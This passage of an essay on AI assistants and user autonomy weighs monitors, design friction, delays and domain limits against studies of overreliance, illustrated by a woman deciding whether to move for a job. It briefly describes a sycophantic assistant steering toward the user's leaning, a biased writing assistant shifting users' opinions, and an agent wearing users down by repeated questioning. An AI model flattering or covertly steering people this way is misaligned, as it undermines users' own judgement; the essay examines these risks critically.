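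A second monitor could check the flags. If it were as good as the first and made independent mistakes, it would keep 405 true flags and about 100 false ones, so about 80% of the remaining flags would be right. But its mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. A conversation in which someone asks for a verdict and answers "perfect" would probably mislead both monitors. A figure like 90% would also be hard to establish, because that takes conversations in which somebody already knows whether the user weighed the reasons.

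Monitoring only the riskiest subjects would help. If 1 relationship conversation in 100 were a true case, then in 100,000 such conversations the same monitor would raise 900 true flags and 990 false ones, so nearly half the flags would be correct. That might be good enough if a flag only made the assistant ask "Is this what you want to say?", but it would be weak grounds for fining a company.

### Months of faultless replies

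A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't detect gradual substitution, since every reply may be faultless. To see whether Ruth was asking about more and more of her life, somebody would have to keep and analyse a year of her private conversations.

False alarms would also accumulate. Suppose a frequent user has 300 innocent conversations a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Nearly every frequent user would come under suspicion, including those who still decide everything for themselves.

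Another approach is to examine the developer instead of the replies. Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy* describes a framework by Paula Subías-Beltrán and Irene Unceta, who want organisations to treat autonomy as a measurable property of a system's design. The framework has 39 diagnostic questions, for use from data collection through to later model updates. This approach suits slow effects better, since a company could check whether its users ask for more verdicts in their second year than in their first. But the company could answer all 39 questions and change nothing, so someone outside it would need to see the answers and have the power to act on them.

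### Skilled competence and authentic values

To design AI systems that prevent slow substitution, we need to know what it damages. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) study people who use AI to support decisions in a domain such as medicine or finance. They divide autonomy within a domain into skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements there, and authentic value formation, which is the capacity to form values and preferences about it that are one's own.

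AI can reduce competence immediately because it gives few signs of failing. Unlike a damaged shovel, a wrong recommendation may look fine, so the user can't tell when to stop and think. Competence can also fade over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do tasks without AI, as they relied on it more.

Damage to values is harder to notice. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in a person's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with an assistant biased for or against it. The bias showed in what people wrote and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it agreed with their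 existing views, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues argue that such shifts could add up over repeated use. They consider this worse than losing a skill, which a person can sometimes recover just by no longer using the AI system.

They make five main proposals:

- **Warnings.** The system tells users when it is more likely to fail, for example because a case is unlike its training data.
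- **Separate tasks.** People and AI systems do different work, or do the same work independently, so that people aren't left correcting a machine. In one breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system each examined the images, and either could send a patient for more tests. This saved work and found more cancers, while the radiologist kept practising.
- **Practice without AI.** People regularly do the task alone, as pilots do in training.
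- **Positive friction.** Small obstacles prompt people to reflect on what they value.
- **Adaptive systems.** The system adjusts to the user's values, so that she doesn't have to adjust to its own.

Separate tasks might suit Ruth best. She could write down which job she favours and why, while the assistant worked out its recommendation without seeing her answer, and then compare the two. An adaptive system might hold her to values she is outgrowing. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well the warnings, the practice and the friction work.

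### Asking for the user's view first

Newer experiments have tested some kinds of friction, mostly in writing tasks. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write a short essay on the four-day working week and then check eight AI-written passages for errors without help. One group wrote without AI. Another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third started with the same model in a tutoring mode, which would write text for them only once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A fourth had to wait for the ordinary chatbot, which unlocked at times copied from the third group, regardless of what they had written.

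| | No AI | Chatbot throughout | Unlocked by own draft | Unlocked by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent checking | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Share of essay copied from AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Messages sent to the AI | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

People who had to take a position first copied less than those with the ordinary chatbot, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation (d = −0.47). They spent almost five minutes longer writing but saved as much time on checking. They rated their effort at 5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.47 in the other group, but did not feel significantly more in control or more willing to put their name to the essay. They were also not significantly better at telling sound passages from flawed ones.

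It is also unclear whether stating a position made the difference. People whose chatbot unlocked on a timer copied just as little, though about two-thirds of those who received the unlock hadn't yet met the requirement and 16 had written nothing. Both groups started in tutoring mode, which may explain much of the result. Su and colleagues also report that a fault kept 14 people in the timer group from getting the unlock they were due.

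For personal decisions, asking first also shows a sycophantic assistant which option to favour, as when Ruth writes that she is leaning towards staying. Withholding her answer until the assistant has made its recommendation would prevent this, but the recommendation would then reflect less of what she cares about.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a real £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who got advice first recorded a preference, then discussed it with ChatGPT or another person before making their final decision. They preferred the advice from AI, but neither kind changed what people did with the money. Recording a preference may have made them less likely to change their minds, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because everyone who got advice had recorded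 one.

Other results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Prompting them to examine the plans' assumptions reduced overreliance more than other prompts did, without adding to their mental load. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three measures meant to make them think failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The measures were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may be the most likely to defer.

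### Questions in place of verdicts

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction on 24 people, who wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each. One chatbot only asked questions, much as Koralus's philosophy tutor would. People rated their sense that the writing was theirs at 4.25 on a five-point scale with this chatbot, compared with 2.00 with an ordinary one. They could later recall 78% of their own text, compared with 38% with the ordinary chatbot.

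The friction had considerable drawbacks. The average time almost doubled, from 3.2 to 6.1 minutes. One participant, who already knew what to argue and needed supporting information, found further questions merely frustrating. Writing without AI was also faster on average than writing with any of the six kinds of friction. It gave people an even stronger sense of ownership (4.71) and better recall (88%), so anyone who cared only about ownership would do better not to use AI.

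Another version made people draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. It caused the smallest increase in frustration and raised ownership to 3.04, but it didn't reliably improve recall. People also found ways around the obstacles. When a chatbot required at least twenty words, one participant padded a request with repeated letters.

Questions can also affect the decision itself. In the randomised trial in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, people who discussed their careers with the agent ended up less committed to their plans than people who answered the same questions in a journal. The journal asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again whenever someone hesitated. The repeated asking was associated with the added doubt, although the trial wasn't designed to show that one caused the other. Some of these people may have had good reason to doubt their plans. But an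 assistant that asked Ruth five times whether she was sure about staying could wear her down without expressing an opinion.

The paper therefore advises designers to limit such demands and let people decline to decide. That option is worth protecting because Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with access to AI advice rarely said they didn't know.

### Reasons on both sides

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes Miller's proposal that decision-support systems give the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, would go further by having AI agents argue against one another, with one as devil's advocate. They expect the disagreement to make people think, but haven't tested this on users.

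Reasons help only if people check them. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Ruth can check a claim about rents in a minute, but she would have to think through most of the decision herself to check "You would come to resent your father if you stayed". Listing sources may help with factual claims. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites research in which answers with sources were associated with less overreliance.

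Both options also need real support. A rule that required equal space for each would mislead the man who wants to try a herbal remedy, because an honest account would almost entirely favor chemotherapy.

### Delays

A delay can come before the assistant's answer or before the user's action. A delay before the answer mostly annoys people. Chen and Gero dropped designs with long waits because the waits might feel like a punishment. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on brief pauses in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened when there was too much. Even a fifteen-second delay on each of twenty replies a day adds up to about thirty hours a year.

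A delay before the action can be rarer and more useful. If the assistant held Ruth's resignation letter until the next morning, she would have time to read it and withdraw it. The delay would inconvenience her little, and she could switch it off when a deadline was close. It would have to exclude emergencies, and it would achieve nothing if she approved the letter the next morning without reading it.

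Any of these measures may also drive people away. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers, describes one participant who copied the AI's output word for word and rejected friction outright. The paper warns of friction fatigue and says friction should be "a *nudge*, not a *trap*". Su and colleagues stopped participants from pasting text from other windows, but at home Ruth could open a rival chatbot that gave her a verdict at once.

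### Limits by domain

The bluntest measure is to bar assistants from recommending anything on certain subjects. This is easier to enforce than a general rule, and it makes most sense for voting, where the harm falls on other people and voters have many other sources of advice. A ban on health recommendations would be dangerous, because someone who can't see a doctor for three weeks may need to hear today that a lump requires attention. A ban on relationship recommendations would mostly affect people who have nobody else to ask.

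Conversations also change subject. Ruth's might begin with a request to improve her CV, which no sensible limit would forbid. The assistant suggests stressing her willingness to relocate, then asks which cities she would consider, and she answers that it depends on her father. A limit on family decisions would then stop the assistant from giving an opinion, but she would already have a CV that describes her as ready to move.
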